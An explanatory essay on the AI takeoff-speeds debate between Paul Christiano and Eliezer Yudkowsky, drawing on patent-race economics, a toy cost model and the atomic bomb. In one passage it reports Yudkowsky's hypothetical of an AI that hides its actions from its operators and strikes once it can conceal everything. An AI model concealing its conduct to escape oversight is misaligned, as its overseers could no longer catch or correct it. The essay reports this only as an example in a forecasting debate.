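# The argument that valuable AI will arrive first in weaker versions that people build and sell

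## The argument as stated in February 2018

Before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to overturn the world, someone will probably build and sell a weaker one that still changes the world a great deal. This is because many people will be trying to build powerful AI, which would be very lucrative, and a worse version of almost anything is easier to make than a better one.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which he published on his blog on 24 February 2018. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had published a parallel argument the day before, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). Both pieces were more about whether extremely capable AI might arrive in a world much like that of 2018, or after some years in which lesser systems had already remade the economy, than about the date it would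 arrive.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined it more narrowly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the time it takes to get from AGI to intelligence far beyond the human level. Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, objects that both endpoints are vague, and prefers to define takeoff by what AI does in the world. Christiano had already done this, using the output of the world economy.

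A "discontinuity" is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate, on some stated measure. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years the old trend would have taken to deliver the same gain. For example, it finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in chess program ratings in 2007. It excludes cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time, since these can be infinitely large without mattering to anyone. The first scooter of a given brand, for instance, is infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. Among measures that people care about, AI Impacts found jumps of more than about ten years to be rare, having verified around five. It knew of no convincing reason to expect another near AGI, though it called the question open.

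### The debate of 2008

By February 2018, the dispute was almost ten years old. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers the whole exchange as an ebook.

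Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions over decades, each making the next one possible, and no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve explosively within a few hours to a few years, which they both called "foom". The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his reasoning that once an AI is improving itself, the process should either peter out or explode, and that steady growth would require a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns.

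Hanson also thought that the first human-like AIs would be copies of scanned human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain scanning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later dispute, describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Ben Garfinkel credits the 2018 essay with a good deal of influence on a shift away from the fast view among people who work on AI risk.

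### What "slow" means

Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern on other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Without that requirement the test would be trivial, because output will normally also double over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

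Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano also stated the argument in terms of growth rates. He argued that AI that is "merely very powerful" and produces perhaps 50% growth will arrive years before AI strong enough to produce 100% growth. On the fast view, as Christiano described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. So for any given date at which superintelligence arrives, a slow takeoff means that AI has larger effects earlier, because weaker systems are already transforming things in years when, on the fast view, AI has little visible effect.

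Yudkowsky disliked this framing. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which he answers the essay passage by passage and then argues with Christiano directly. He points out that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so they also expect to wait longer for large effects. This seems fair as a description of what people tend to believe. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* answers that if weaker AI speeds up research along the way, then for a given difficulty of the problem, superintelligence also arrives sooner.

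He also rejects the picture of the fast view, since he doesn't expect 3,000% growth at any point. He mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, with economic statistics never registering the change. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will precede it. So the test does separate the two men's views, although it looks odd. Thomas Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, complains that the test is arbitrary and that people use "slow takeoff" to smuggle in further assumptions, such as that the public will have woken up or that AI will be easier to control. The choice of four years is indeed arbitrary, but Christiano's definition contains neither of those assumptions.

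A takeoff can be continuous and still be extremely fast by human standards. Christiano saw AI as one more step in a very long history of accelerating growth, with no sudden break in output or even in its growth rate.

### The steps

Set out in order, Christiano's basic argument runs like this:

1. Many people will be trying to build very powerful AI. They will see it coming and invest heavily.
2. A slightly worse version is easier to build, so it becomes possible sooner.
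3. The slightly worse version would have almost as large an effect. Economic growth would be almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great.
4. Somebody therefore builds the worse version first, and the most powerful AI arrives in a world that AI has already transformed.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the usual explanation for why a worse version should be easier to build. Most technologies combine many small innovations, and you can usually get fairly good results while some of them are still missing. Even if each component goes abruptly from not working to working, the usefulness of the whole still climbs smoothly. If a team can do something well after a year, it can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years. According to the essay, this fails when physics requires every piece to be in place before anything happens, or when so few people are trying that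 one small group can make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else notices. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception in the historical record.

Much of *Takeoff speeds* consists of the same move, applied to one proposed reason for a jump after another. Perhaps AI takes off once it can improve itself? Before there is AI that is great at self-improvement, Christiano answers, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre kind will already have quickened research somewhat. Perhaps powerful AI will spread through the economy at once, while the AI of 2018 took years to install? Then there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. Or perhaps everything changes when the last human leaves a production process and a bottleneck disappears. By that point, he thinks, the humans will have been adding only modestly to output. (The comparison between humans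 and chimpanzees, which he considered the best argument against him, gets a different kind of answer.)

It is easy to nod along to this, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that people do.

He says the argument slips from "before" to "five years before", when it might be five days. If one grants the four steps, they establish the order of events but not the length of the gap. A system that is mediocre at self-improvement could precede the great one by a month or an hour, and all four steps would still hold. The case for a longer gap needs a further reason, and in Christiano's essay much of that reason has to do with investors.

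### The financing step

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. A developer who can afford to train a very powerful system can therefore run a huge number of copies as soon as training ends, which seems to make a sudden jump likely. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, Christiano argues that if a project can find $X of funding for an AGI capable of world domination, another developer could have spent $X/2 six months earlier on an AGI that would merely transform the world. That investment would almost certainly have paid off through six months of "absurd profits". Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a fairly large military advantage and used it to take the later project's assets.

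Invented figures show why this is attractive. Suppose the final project costs $100 billion and the earlier one costs half that. World output is very roughly $100 trillion a year. A system that raised it by 2% would create about $1 trillion of value in six months, and its owners would recover their $50 billion by keeping a twentieth of that. A system that "radically" transformed the world would raise output by far more than 2%. If half the money is enough to build such a system, it's hard to see why nobody would fund it.

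However, one such step covers only six months, and the test requires four years. Christiano's sentence describes a single step, but repeating it gives a cost of $X/4 a year before the end, $X/8 eighteen months before, and so on. Eight halvings cover four years and bring the cost down to $X/256, or about $390 million in the example. Even with eager investors, whether a system that cheap, or its successors over the next year or two, would be good enough to get the world economy growing at 19% a year depends on how much of the value survives each halving.

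Yudkowsky objects to the same step, which he thinks makes sense only to someone who has already ruled out thresholds. Suppose an AGI got its power by crossing a line between improvements that fizzle out and improvements that compound. Half the training budget may then buy a system whose improvements still fizzle out. He accepts that companies will make money along the way. Somebody might sell superhuman machine translation very profitably for six months, he says, without doubling world output or changing the final outcome. He and Christiano can therefore agree that weaker versions will be on sale first, while disagreeing about how much those versions will matter.

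### Four premises and two replies

The argument rests on four premises that are worth keeping apart:

- a crowd of seekers: many capable people and firms are after the same goal;
- spending that buys progress: more money gets you closer, and less money gets you part of the way;
- a weaker version that keeps most of the value;
- a value visible in advance, so that investors pay for the weaker version before somebody else finishes the stronger one.

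Christiano never lists them this way, and the last is easy to miss because it is implicit in his expectation that people will see AGI coming.

In one of his two main replies, Yudkowsky denies that the weaker version keeps most of the value. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that a system with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. In his example, a small gain in ability completely changes the behavior of an AI that wants to act against its operators. The AI does nothing while it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, because it would get caught, but it strikes once it can conceal everything.

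In some of Yudkowsky's other examples, the weaker version works well but has little effect because the obstacle lies outside the technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little when nearly all of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. An AI that drives well earns nothing on the road until regulators allow it there. Yudkowsky expects most of the economy to be like this, so he expects AI to have little effect on output until it is strong enough to ignore the rules altogether.

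Christiano finds this implausible for the whole world at once. Some jurisdictions may refuse to build things, but there is plenty of room for improvement in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centers. He also argues that if a prototype can go straight from doing nothing to ending the world, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear just as suddenly. By the end of the conversation he concludes that Yudkowsky doesn't predict such products, largely because of regulation. That makes the disagreement hard to test, since sales figures were the most natural place to look for sudden jumps. AI Impacts gives a more general answer to thresholds, which is that people will spend heavily to cross a threshold early if crossing it is valuable enough. It illustrates this with an imagined gun.

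In his other reply, Yudkowsky denies that the value is visible in advance. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", an important truth that can be discovered but that few people know or are looking for. AI as a whole might attract enormous sums while hardly any of the money goes to the path that leads to AGI. Someone could then spend $1 billion on that path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Spending also doesn't buy the needed progress, because nobody knows what to pay for.

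He does not say that AGI must be like this. He accepts that the first route to it could be one that many people already follow profitably, as in chipmaking, where many small innovations add up to steady improvement every year, but he objects to treating that as the default. Christiano doubts that a technique for general problem-solving could be useless for everything people already do with machine learning. He adds that the relevant technology surely includes using AI to automate AI research, where he expects a great deal of money to go.

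The two replies are independent. A secret may have a valuable weaker version that nobody thought to build, and a goal that everyone is pursuing may have weaker versions that are worth nothing. A historical case that supports one reply may therefore not support the other.

### What Christiano did not claim

He did not deny that there would be an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth that follows when AI gets good at improving AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours released in October 2018, he said that people working on AI safety roughly agree that progress will probably have exploded by the time AI reaches human level, but disagree about what happens before then. In 2021 he sketched how the explosion might go. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The speed may double again six months later, and again three months after that.

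Christiano's claim is about practical effect. If the last system can achieve runaway growth in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and that one would have got there first. He did not claim that some earlier system will contain 90% of the technology in the final one, and he declined to when Yudkowsky pressed him in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He also accepts that individual projects can make leaps. Teams that are behind make them all the time, he says, but the leading projects have already made the easy gains, and giant ones are hard to find there.

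*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the 2021 conversation, he said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year, because nobody would have had time to build the versions in between.

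## The economics of the argument, through an imagined gun

Steady technical progress can still produce sudden changes in what a technology is worth. If boats get a little better every year, then one year they can reach the next island for the first time. AI Impacts discussed this objection as "payoff thresholds" and answered that theory gives more reason to expect steady progress in value than in technical performance, because people will pay a lot to cross a valuable threshold early.

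Suppose that a gun firing at just over 500 meters per second is a hundred times more useful than one firing at just under 500, and that extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Today's guns fire at 100 m/s. Anyone who can make the 500 m/s gun can charge a hundred times more for it, so gun makers will work on it even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it goes on sale, bullet speed jumps fivefold. But buyers pay far more for a far better gun, so usefulness per dollar hardly changes.

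Suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth about that, while the fast gun is worth $10,000. As long as the fast gun costs $1 million to make, nobody makes it. Production methods improve, and the first one goes on sale when the cost falls to about $10,000. At that point, a dollar buys as much usefulness as it did before. After that, value for money improves only as fast as costs keep falling.

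AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and says it doesn't know how well supported the argument is, though it finds some support in the cost-effectiveness of nuclear weapons. It also points out that anyone who expects a threshold still has to explain why AGI in particular should have one.

If this argument works, it rules out a surprise in which somebody gets a hundredfold gain for very little money. Christiano's claim is different because it also requires a weaker version that is worth building. In the example, nobody sells a 300 m/s gun, because it would cost more than an ordinary gun and be barely more useful. Guns therefore go from 100 to 500 m/s with nothing in between, and the cost of the new guns doesn't make them any less dangerous to an army facing them.

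A gun maker pays to make each gun, but an AI developer pays much of the cost before the first copy exists. The equivalent comparison for AI is therefore between the whole development budget and everything the developer expects to earn from the product.

### A model with two versions

The following numbers are invented to illustrate when a weaker version comes first. They are not estimates about AI.

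Suppose the cost of developing any product halves every year, as methods and computers improve. A firm builds a product as soon as the cost falls to the product's value, the total the firm expects to earn from it. A strong version would cost $160 billion today and is worth $20 billion, so a firm would build it in three years. A weak version always costs half as much as the strong one.

| Version | Cost today | Value | Breaks even after |
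| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | $160 billion | $20 billion | 3 years |
| Weak, keeps most of the value | $80 billion | $16 billion | 2.3 years |
| Weak, nearly worthless | $80 billion | $2 billion | 5.3 years |

If the weak version is worth $16 billion, it goes on sale about eight months before the strong one arrives. If it is worth $2 billion, it wouldn't break even until more than two years after the strong one, and by then nobody would have a reason to build it.

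The number of years each version takes is the number of times its cost must halve to equal its value, or log₂(cost ÷ value). The weak version therefore comes first only if its share of the full version's value is larger than its share of the full version's cost. Here it needs half the cost, so it must be worth more than $10 billion, which is half the full version's value.

By the same arithmetic, a weaker version's lead is log₂(share of value ÷ share of cost) multiplied by the time costs take to halve. For the $16 billion version, this is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) × 1 year, or 0.68 years. Even if that version kept all of the value, it would lead by only one year. A four-year lead requires a share of the value sixteen times the share of the cost, such as half the value at a thirty-second of the cost.

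The lead also shrinks if costs fall faster. If they halved every month, perhaps because AI was doing the research, an eight-month lead would become three weeks. This is one way to make sense of Yudkowsky's complaint that "before" might mean five days before. Christiano can answer that there is a series of weaker versions, and that the earliest useful one could precede the strongest by many years. That is right, but each version then has to pass the test against its successors.

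In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky denies that a forerunner with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He can't think of a clear case of one that did, and knows of no predecessor to Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up a tenth as valuable. By the rule above, the 95% matters less than the cost of the missing 5%. If the last 5% of the technology takes more than 90% of the money, a forerunner with 10% of the value comes first. If it takes only 5% of the money, the forerunner needs more than 95% of the value to come first.

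The model understates Christiano's case in one respect, because it treats the two versions as separate purchases. Often the weaker version is a stage in developing the stronger one. A developer who is going to pay for the strong version anyway will have the weak one partway through, and can profit from it if it brings in more than it costs to sell. Even the $2 billion version might then go on sale first, but a product worth only that much wouldn't do much to transform the world before the stronger one arrived.

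### Why anyone would build at break-even

Competition forces a firm to build a product at the moment when doing so makes no profit. A firm without rivals that discounted future profits at 10% a year would do best to wait until about year 6 to build the strong version, when the cost has fallen to $2.5 billion.

*Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) analyzed this problem, and *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock, 1986) applied the analysis to farmland. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would earn 100 this year, and 10 more each year after that. The best time to move is in ten years, when the West catches up. But whoever arrives first keeps the land forever, so it's worth moving in year 9 and losing 10 to get it. Someone else will therefore move in year 8, losing 20 that year and 10 the next, and others will move earlier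 still. At a 10% discount rate, someone takes the plot right away, when the early losses exactly cancel the later gains, so the race uses up the whole value of the land.

The gun argument has the same structure, with development costs in place of bad harvests, so the assumptions behind the farmland result matter here too. These are that everyone knows the plot exists and how its value will grow, that there are enough farmers to compete for it, and that the winner keeps everything that follows. Haddock shows that if the title expires, as a patent does, the reward is smaller and people have less reason to come early.

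*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys later models of the same kind. In one of them, by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985), two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each wants to be first at the most profitable date, so each plans to adopt slightly before the other. The planned date gets earlier until adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second. This result requires that the firms see each other's moves almost at once and that neither can commit to waiting.

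Competition can also collapse. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, show that an arbitrarily small head start can make a rival quit, even though the rival might still have made the discovery first by luck. This happens when the race would lose money for both firms if neither gave up, and the leader can make sure of staying ahead. Once the rival quits, the leader is presumably no longer under pressure to build at break-even, and the date could move from year 3 toward year 6. Rivals may stay in the race if the research has several stages, so that a follower can finish one of them first, or if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Both conditions seem plausible for AI.

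Real firms can also be much slower than this suggests. Hoppe's example is the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking from 1949. The first major American producer to adopt it waited until 1964. The furnace accounted for about 12% of American steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. These firms were adopting an existing technology, which ought to be easier than developing a new one.

### Racing with an unfinished product

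Many patent-race models contain only one prize and cover how hard firms compete for a given invention, so we can't use them to learn about weaker versions. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum 1989) surveys the standard symmetric models, in which the firms are identical and the first to invent takes the whole reward. In several of the early ones, past research doesn't improve a firm's present chances, so no firm can get ahead.

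*Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) lets quality vary. Two firms can use a technology that improves at a constant rate, and each can release only one product. The paper describes two possible outcomes. In one, a firm enters early with a low-quality product and enjoys a temporary monopoly, while its rival keeps developing and eventually earns more with a better product. In the paper's worked example, this happens only if buyers differ enough in how much they care about quality. Otherwise, both firms race to be first, and the loser follows later with something better. In both outcomes the worse product goes on sale first, which is close to what Christiano needs.

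According to Hoppe, later work on a version of this model found that the firms always race if quality improves at no cost. If research is expensive enough, however, the race becomes a waiting game in which going second is more profitable, and the first product comes later. AI research is expensive, so the waiting game can't be dismissed.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, find that rivalry can also make the first version worse. In their model, a firm makes no progress until it has a breakthrough, which comes at a random time and is hidden from rivals. Further work then makes the invention more valuable, with diminishing returns, but fear that a rival will patent first can push the firm to patent too early. Using figures from the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s, they calculate that the socially best research time would have been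 43% longer than the actual time, and that patented inventions had only 62% of the value they could have had. They couldn't observe how quickly further research increases a new seed's value, so they chose growth figures to fit the durations and returns in the data. They also say that nobody has systematically measured the importance of the fear of being beaten, and they identify other forces that make firms patent too late.

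These two models support Christiano on one point, that when a weaker version has value, competitors often have good reason to release it before the better one is ready. But both models assume a technology whose value rises gradually with further work, at least once the breakthrough has happened, and Yudkowsky doubts whether AI is like that.

### When the weaker version has little value

AI Impacts' own gun doesn't satisfy the rule. A gun that fires at 499 m/s would cost nearly as much as the 500 m/s gun and be worth about a hundredth as much, so nobody would build it first. AI Impacts uses the example to defend smooth value for money, but Christiano's argument fails in this case.

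*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, names feedback loops as a common cause of such thresholds and gives AIs that build smarter AIs as a possible example. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. This seems like a good reason to start out skeptical, but it tells us little about a loop in which the product does the research.

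AI Impacts also considers a "human-competition threshold", which is set by competition rather than nature. Humans do most of the world's valuable thinking, so a machine's value might jump from small to enormous as it goes from slightly worse than a human to slightly better. Unlike the general argument about thresholds, this would explain why AGI is special, since technologies rarely overtake something as important and widespread as human beings.

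AI Impacts replies that there is no single point at which machines overtake humans. People vary in skill, so a machine can be better than some workers long before it is better than the best. Work also consists of many tasks, and the machine will be ahead on some and behind on others. A small difference in ability would be decisive only if an employer had to choose either the human or the machine for everything. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if human abilities turned out to span a very narrow range on some dimension of thinking that matters everywhere.

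Many small thresholds crossed at different dates add up to a fairly smooth rise in value. A model of takeoff from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, measures progress this way, as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. But the reply is weaker where tasks are hard to separate. AI Impacts uses driving to show the difference. Human drivers already use computers to navigate, so there will be no sudden jump in how well cars find their way. If a computer can drive fast but not safely, though, you can't combine its speed with a human's steering. The reply also depends on the thresholds falling at different dates. If a single general ability carried AI past humans on most tasks at about the same time, value could still jump.

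### When the builder can't keep the value

A weak version can create a lot of value for the world without earning its developer enough to justify building it. Suppose it creates $16 billion of value, but rivals copy it and its developer keeps only $2 billion. If the developer of the strong version keeps all of the $20 billion it creates, the strong version comes first.

This happens only if the loss is unequal. If both developers keep only a tenth of the value they create, both products arrive about 3.3 years later, in the same order and still eight months apart. Yudkowsky describes an unequal loss when he argues that ordinary AI has to wait for regulators' permission, while a sufficiently powerful AI can ignore the rules.

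A firm's existing products also affect which version it builds. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it would earn if it didn't. Suppose a firm makes $15 billion from an older product that either version would replace. The weak version would add $1 billion and the strong one $5 billion, so the firm would skip the weak version and build the strong one after five years. A newcomer has no older product to lose, so it would gain the full $16 billion from the weak version. This is another reason why Christiano's argument depends on many competitors rather than one incumbent.

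There is some evidence that going first often doesn't pay. Hoppe cites a study of 50 markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Patents may help. In a model by Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, they reduce delays and encourage firms to experiment.

### When nobody sees the value, or an idea is missing

Investors act on what they think a product is worth. If they mistake the $16 billion version for a $2 billion one, they will treat it as one, and the strong version will come first even though the weak one would have passed the test.

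The gun argument and Christiano's both fail if people overlook the strong version as well as the weaker ones. Someone who first notices the opportunity in year 6 can then build a $20 billion product for $2.5 billion, and value for money jumps eightfold. Thiel's "secrets" would work like this. Haddock gives the example of the radio spectrum, which nobody in the 1700s could have claimed or auctioned because nobody had imagined it. Even so, he expects competition to use up the value on average, because people will spend money searching for discoveries they can't yet describe. One lucky searcher gets a windfall while the others lose what they spent. For AI, that depends on investors funding enough odd-looking searches, including the one that turns out to matter.

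A missing idea has a similar effect even when everybody knows how valuable the product would be. Suppose both versions need the same insight, which comes in year 6 and can't be sped up with money. By then the weak version costs $1.25 billion and the strong one $2.5 billion. Both become possible on the same day, and a firm that can build only one earns more from the strong one. The weak version was easier to build, but it never gets a period on the market before the strong one. If the insight had come in year 1, it would not have changed when either version arrived. If it had come after two and a half years, the weak version would have had a six-month lead.

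So a missing idea does the most damage when it comes late, after everything else has become cheap. Open Philanthropy's model excludes this possibility by assuming that AGI will come from improving and scaling up current methods. AI Impacts considers it under the "one algorithm" argument, which holds that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in one or a few steps. It answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

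## Nuclear weapons, the exception both sides accept

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a technology that arrived without a useful weaker version. Yudkowsky cites it against the gradualists. Christiano accepts it as an exception, and adds in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that gradualism makes no strong prediction about the bomb. They disagree about whether AI resembles the bomb, and about how often other technologies have.

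### Why no half-strength bomb came first

Explosives before 1945 released chemical energy, which comes from rearranging atoms. A nuclear bomb releases energy by splitting their nuclei. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and the weakest nuclear entry, the decay of tritium, which gives about 580,000 megajoules. Uranium can give about 80 million.

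This gap made a powerful bomb possible, but it doesn't explain why the first one was powerful. Grace points out that jet cars can go much faster than piston-engine cars, yet the first jet cars to take the speed record beat it only slightly. The first nuclear bomb could likewise have wasted so much of its energy that it was barely better than TNT.

Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, wasted nearly all of its uranium. Only about 1.3% of the 64 kg it contained split, yet the 4,400 kg bomb exploded with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013).

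| Explosive | Kilotons per kilogram | Compared with TNT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TNT | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Little Boy (Hiroshima, 1945) | 0.0034 | 3,400 times |
| Fat Man (Nagasaki, 1945) | 0.0043 | 4,300 times |
| Many later American weapons | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 million times |
| Highest achieved in practice | about 6 | about 6 million times |

In one sense, a weaker version did come first. Little Boy released less than a thousandth as much energy per kilogram as the best bombs that followed. That was still thousands of times more than any earlier bomb, and one bomb was enough to destroy a city.

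Bombs much weaker than that are hard to make because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, called the critical mass. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Grace explains that using less uranium or holding it together less firmly also lets more neutrons escape, so weakening a bomb in either way soon prevents a nuclear explosion altogether.

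A commenter on Grace's post objected, correctly, that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A badly made bomb "fizzles", blowing itself apart before it has released much energy, and the United States later built a small weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that a weak bomb that costs as much as a strong one might as well not exist. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, about 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget was spent on building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. A fizzle needs much of the same material, so it would have had a large share of the full bomb's cost and a tiny share of its value. That combination keeps a weaker version from coming first. Christiano likewise says that you can't make nuclear weapons cheaper by making them weaker or less reliable.

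The timing also mattered. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts the history in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Within about a week of the news getting out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction. All five major powers of the Second World War started bomb programs. The American program spent $15 million in three years under a badly run committee, then $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak it employed a thousandth of the country's population.

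Grace infers that by the time physicists understood the bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous cost. This is another case of an idea arriving late, though it wasn't a secret in Thiel's sense, because five governments were pursuing it. Grace adds that if people could buy toothpaste only by the bucket, they would buy a bucket. Similarly, a government that couldn't buy a small nuclear capability bought a large one, and the war made it willing to pay more.

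*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warns against crediting the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to the physics of a critical mass, because learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was also part of the progress. A commenter there describes this sort of thing as choosing the time window and the measure to suit a story. The warning seems fair as history, but the years of building factories didn't give anyone a weaker but usable bomb.

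### The arithmetic of criticality

Yudkowsky also uses an example from nuclear physics that has little to do with bombs. Christiano had argued that mediocre self-improvement would come first, and Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops, such as the one in a nuclear pile (an early kind of reactor), don't behave like that.

Let *k* be the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. One neutron then leads to *k* in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

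1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*).

When *k* is 0.99, one neutron leads to a total of 100, counting itself, and when *k* is 0.999, it leads to 1,000. When *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something stops it, such as an operator pushing in a control rod or the pile destroying itself.

Yudkowsky points out that a small change in a pile's neutron multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies down into one that runs away. He says the builders of the first self-sustaining pile, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, did have an almost critical pile first, but only about an hour earlier. He expects mediocre AI self-improvement to precede the great kind by perhaps a month.

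Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that people confuse two different jumps. One happens when a single pile goes from inert to extremely reactive as somebody adds material. The other is the jump in the power of explosives between 1940 and 1945, which came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Chain reactions don't explain that second jump, because older explosives used them too. Nobody knew until 1938 that concentrating uranium mattered, so even if bombs had improved steadily from then until 1945, each of those years would still have been worth about a thousand years of earlier progress. The history of the bomb is therefore no evidence that AI will have a critical point. Yudkowsky's argument about feedback doesn't depend on that history, however, so this objection doesn't affect it.

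I think the best gradualist answer is in how many generations have to pass before the two piles look different.

| Generations | Total neutrons at *k* = 0.999 | Total neutrons at *k* = 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

After 100 generations the difference is about 10%. In a bomb, a generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the early part of the table passes too quickly for anyone to notice. In AI research, a generation is the time it takes one improvement to help produce the next. If that is a month, 100 generations take more than eight years.

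Christiano replied along these lines in 2021. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers when it doubles its ability every ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. He thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could in principle improve itself without limit given a little engineering, though far more slowly than humanity did, and its computers would probably break first. On this view, passing *k* = 1 matters less than the later point at which the loop starts to outpace everyone else, after running slowly for some time.

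The formula also supports the gradualists when *k* is below 1. Suppose human researchers supply a steady stream of improvements, and each improvement leads, through AI, to *k* more. The total rate of progress eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) times what the humans would achieve alone, which is double when *k* is 0.5 and tenfold when it is 0.9. AI that doubled the pace of research would be extremely valuable, and people would notice it well before the process could run without them.

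All of this depends on *k* rising slowly and each generation continuing to take a long time. If one idea took *k* from 0.5 to 1.5, there would be no tenfold stage, and if AI ran its own experiments in minutes, 10,000 generations could fit into a few weeks. Until somebody measures those speeds, we can't tell from the arithmetic which of the two men is right.

### What the bomb cost

AI Impacts finds that the bomb raised explosive power per unit of mass by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But it may not have made explosive power any cheaper. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton.

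This evidence is weak, as AI Impacts says. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before takeoff, whether he knew what his bomb cost, and the pilot guessed about $25 million. The TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the casing. Christiano compared the cost per death instead. He estimated that the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with all the development spending included. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs, he thought they were about ten times cheaper by this measure.

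On either measure, the first bombs were not good value, as the argument from the imagined gun would lead us to expect. Grace suggests that the United States could have built the bomb more cheaply by taking longer but, because it was at war, may have kept paying for speed until the bomb cost about as much as older weapons for the same effect. This fits Ord's account, in which the project tried every method of separating uranium at once to improve its odds.

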